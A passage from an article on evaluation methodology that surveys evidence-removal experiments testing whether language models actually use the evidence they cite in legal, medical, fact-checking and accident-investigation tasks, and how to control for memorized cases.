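Andrew then had a language model delete the time information from other notes without marking the gaps. On the 238 notes with the cleanest deletions, the share Mistral answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7%. On 452 notes with only light rewording, it hardly changed (72.3% and 72.1%). Mistral did react to missing evidence, but the result overstates how well, because Andrew kept only deletions after which Mistral itself, acting as a judge, could no longer find the answer. A smaller classifier that had learned to abstain from notes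 with marked gaps did much worse. It answered all 81 of its notes with unmarked gaps, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%.

A warning about a source can also change which text a model relies on. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had four models check whether cited documents were still in force, using a record with some entries missing. Labeling the record as unverified or incomplete made three of the models go back to relying mostly on the documents, and they repeated the false alarms they had raised without the record.

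The tester should use the same prompt for the full text, the marked removal and the control removal. Any symbol that marks a gap should appear in both shortened versions. The numbering of the benefit appeal would also reveal the removal, since a list that jumps from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 8 shows where sentences are missing. The tester should renumber the sentences or leave the numbers out.

### Remembered cases

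A model that has memorized a published ruling can give the right answer even after the evidence is removed. The small drop in its confidence would then not show how it handles a new case. Many legal test sets carry this risk. In *Vichara*, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, reached an F1 score of 80.3 on the 56 Indian cases that Malik and colleagues had published in 2021, and its training data may have included those rulings.

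When a model reaches a verdict without relevant evidence, it is hard to tell whether it relied on memory or something else. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models 300 real-world claims with only passages written for other claims. Single models and multi-step procedures still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, even though they could answer "not enough information". The researchers don't count all of these verdicts as errors, since a model may have known the answer.

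*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* gives stronger hints that models answer from memory. It repeatedly removed the evidence a model had cited and asked the model to check the claim again. After four rounds, GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, but only 1% on claims about scientific papers. Llama 3.1 8B kept 32% and 7%. Models have probably memorized more of Wikipedia than of research abstracts, but the Wikipedia texts may also have had more usable evidence left.

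A simple first check is to give the model only the name, date and court of a case and ask for the outcome. If it does clearly better than it would by always giving the most common outcome, it probably remembers some of the rulings. For the main test, there are three kinds of safer documents:

- **Unpublished cases** are the safest, but the tester needs permission to use them and must make sure that the provider doesn't keep them for training.
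- **Recent cases** work if the court decided them after the model's training data ends and the model has no access to a search engine. They have to be replaced as new models appear.
- **Altered cases** are easy to make from published ones. Changing names, dates and places makes a case harder to recognize, but a distinctive set of facts may still give it away.

The tester can also alter the evidence so that the correct answer changes. In one example from *MedEinst* (2026), two patient records differ only in one item of the medical history, which is a collapsed lung in one record and a blood clot in the other. A model that recognizes the original case, or relies on the overall pattern of symptoms, will miss the difference.

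Wang and colleagues built 11,478 pairs of case descriptions from published criminal cases. Each pair differs in one decisive condition, such as whether the accused acted in self-defense. A language model wrote the altered versions, and law students checked all of them. High scores on such pairs can be misleading. After fine-tuning on the pairs, Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 of 98.87 on new pairs. But when the researchers removed decisive evidence from cases in another collection, the model still classified the charge as established 96.5% of the time. It had probably learned to recognize how the altered versions were written.

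### Cited evidence and used evidence

A prompted model can explain its answer and may well cite sentences 3 and 7 of the benefit appeal. Such an explanation is plausible but may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. To find out, the tester has to remove the cited sentences and ask again in a new session, where the model can't see its earlier reasoning.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether models' explanations of their own classifications are faithful. In one method, called redaction, the model erases the words it identifies as important and then classifies the remaining text, to show whether its prediction changes. They also had models list the important words, or rewrite the text so that the label would change. No method was reliable for every model and task. When the task was to classify a text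 as positive or negative, rewriting was the most faithful method for Llama 2, listing words for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B.

Newer models do better than these older ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much more likely to produce rewrites that changed their own predictions (a correlation of 0.87 with model size). Their edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked. Writing a text with the opposite label shows that a model understands the task, but the model may still have relied on something else in the original when classifying it.

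The fact-checking experiment with repeated removals directly tested whether models use the evidence they cite. Removing the cited evidence once reduced accuracy on FEVER by 55% of its original value for GPT-4o-mini and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some models then cited an irrelevant sentence for the same verdict. A version of Llama fine-tuned in the ordinary way was 96% accurate but lost only 11% of that accuracy. It had trained only on claims with complete evidence, so it may have learned never to answer "not enough information", whether or not it used the evidence. When the researchers added training examples without the evidence, the drop in accuracy rose to 99%.

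Models can also fail to use evidence they can identify. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge the urgency of emergency patients from 425 simulated conversations with a nurse. Removing parts of the conversation after the patient's opening complaint hardly changed the models' agreement with the correct urgency levels, yet Claude and GPT could list warning signs from those later parts when asked. On 50 of the conversations, three clinicians reached agreement scores of at least 0.887, where 1 is perfect, and the best model reached 0.295.

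The later text may still have affected the models' answers, because an agreement score can stay the same if some answers improve and others get worse. In the four models whose token probabilities the researchers examined, the correct level became less probable as the conversation went on, so the later text did affect them.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where removing a sentence the model never cited changes the answer. If this happened with sentence 5 of the benefit appeal, on the claimant's nineteen years with one employer, the written reasoning would have omitted a possible shortcut. The tester should therefore remove the expert's sentences, the model's cited sentences and control sentences separately. The new explanation is also worth reading, because if it mentions a specialist's finding after sentence 3 is gone, the model has either remembered the case or invented the finding.

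### Removal experiments in medicine, law and accident investigation

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the expert-marked design. Clinicians ranked the most important clues in 40 rare medical cases, then removed or generalized them step by step. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. The model depended on the clues, but the study did not remove other text as a control, and a doctor might also have missed many of the diagnoses without the clues.

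Liao and colleagues tested whether models use medical evidence sensibly. They ran five open models on 500 cases with every combination of eight findings. Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest combined effects and rejected 11 as invalid. In some of these, the absence of recent travel raised a model's confidence in an unrelated disease such as asthma. Removing one finding at a time revealed none of the 11, and removing pairs revealed four.

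For legal cases, the best evidence comes from a second experiment by Wang and colleagues. They wrote four versions of each of 200 criminal cases: the full facts, a shorter version with enough evidence, a version without some decisive evidence, and the bare accusation. Only the first two versions establish the charge, so the second serves as a control for the effect of removing text.

| Model | Rejected the charge despite enough evidence | Rejected the charge without enough evidence | Difference |
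|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.25% | 37.00% | 33.75 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.25% | 15.75% | 15.50 points |

Removing the evidence affected both models' answers, but they still labeled most of the unsupported charges "established". This could be because the models had memorized the cases or because they tend to answer "established" in general. The bare accusations are also much shorter than the controls, so length may explain part of the difference. *NyayaRAG* (2025) removed the relevant statutes instead of the facts, and its F1 score for predicting Indian judgments fell from 63.96 to 57.53.

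Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, controlled for length more strictly. Their models investigated accidents and vehicle defects by requesting evidence from a case file, then decided whether it was enough to close the case. For 23 cases, the researchers removed either all the evidence behind the conclusion or the same number of other items. The accuracy figures come from a larger set of 64 cases and are the average of two accuracies, one for cases that should close and one for cases that should not.

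| Model | Accuracy | Closed after control removal | Closed after evidence removal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 100.0% | 92.8% | −7.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on investigations | 69.2% | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 points |
| The same, then rewarded for correct decisions | 83.3% | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 points |
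| GPT-6 Sol | 81.8% | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 points |

Gemini was more accurate than the fine-tuned model, but its output changed much less when the evidence was removed. Rewarding correct decisions made the fine-tuned model more accurate and less dependent on the evidence. A rule based only on which agency had investigated the case was 83.0% accurate, so a shortcut was available.

With 23 cases, the differences are uncertain. The comparison also favors GPT-6 Sol, because the researchers removed the evidence that this model had cited. GPT-6 Sol still closed about a third of the cases without any of that evidence, though some of the files may have contained other sufficient evidence.
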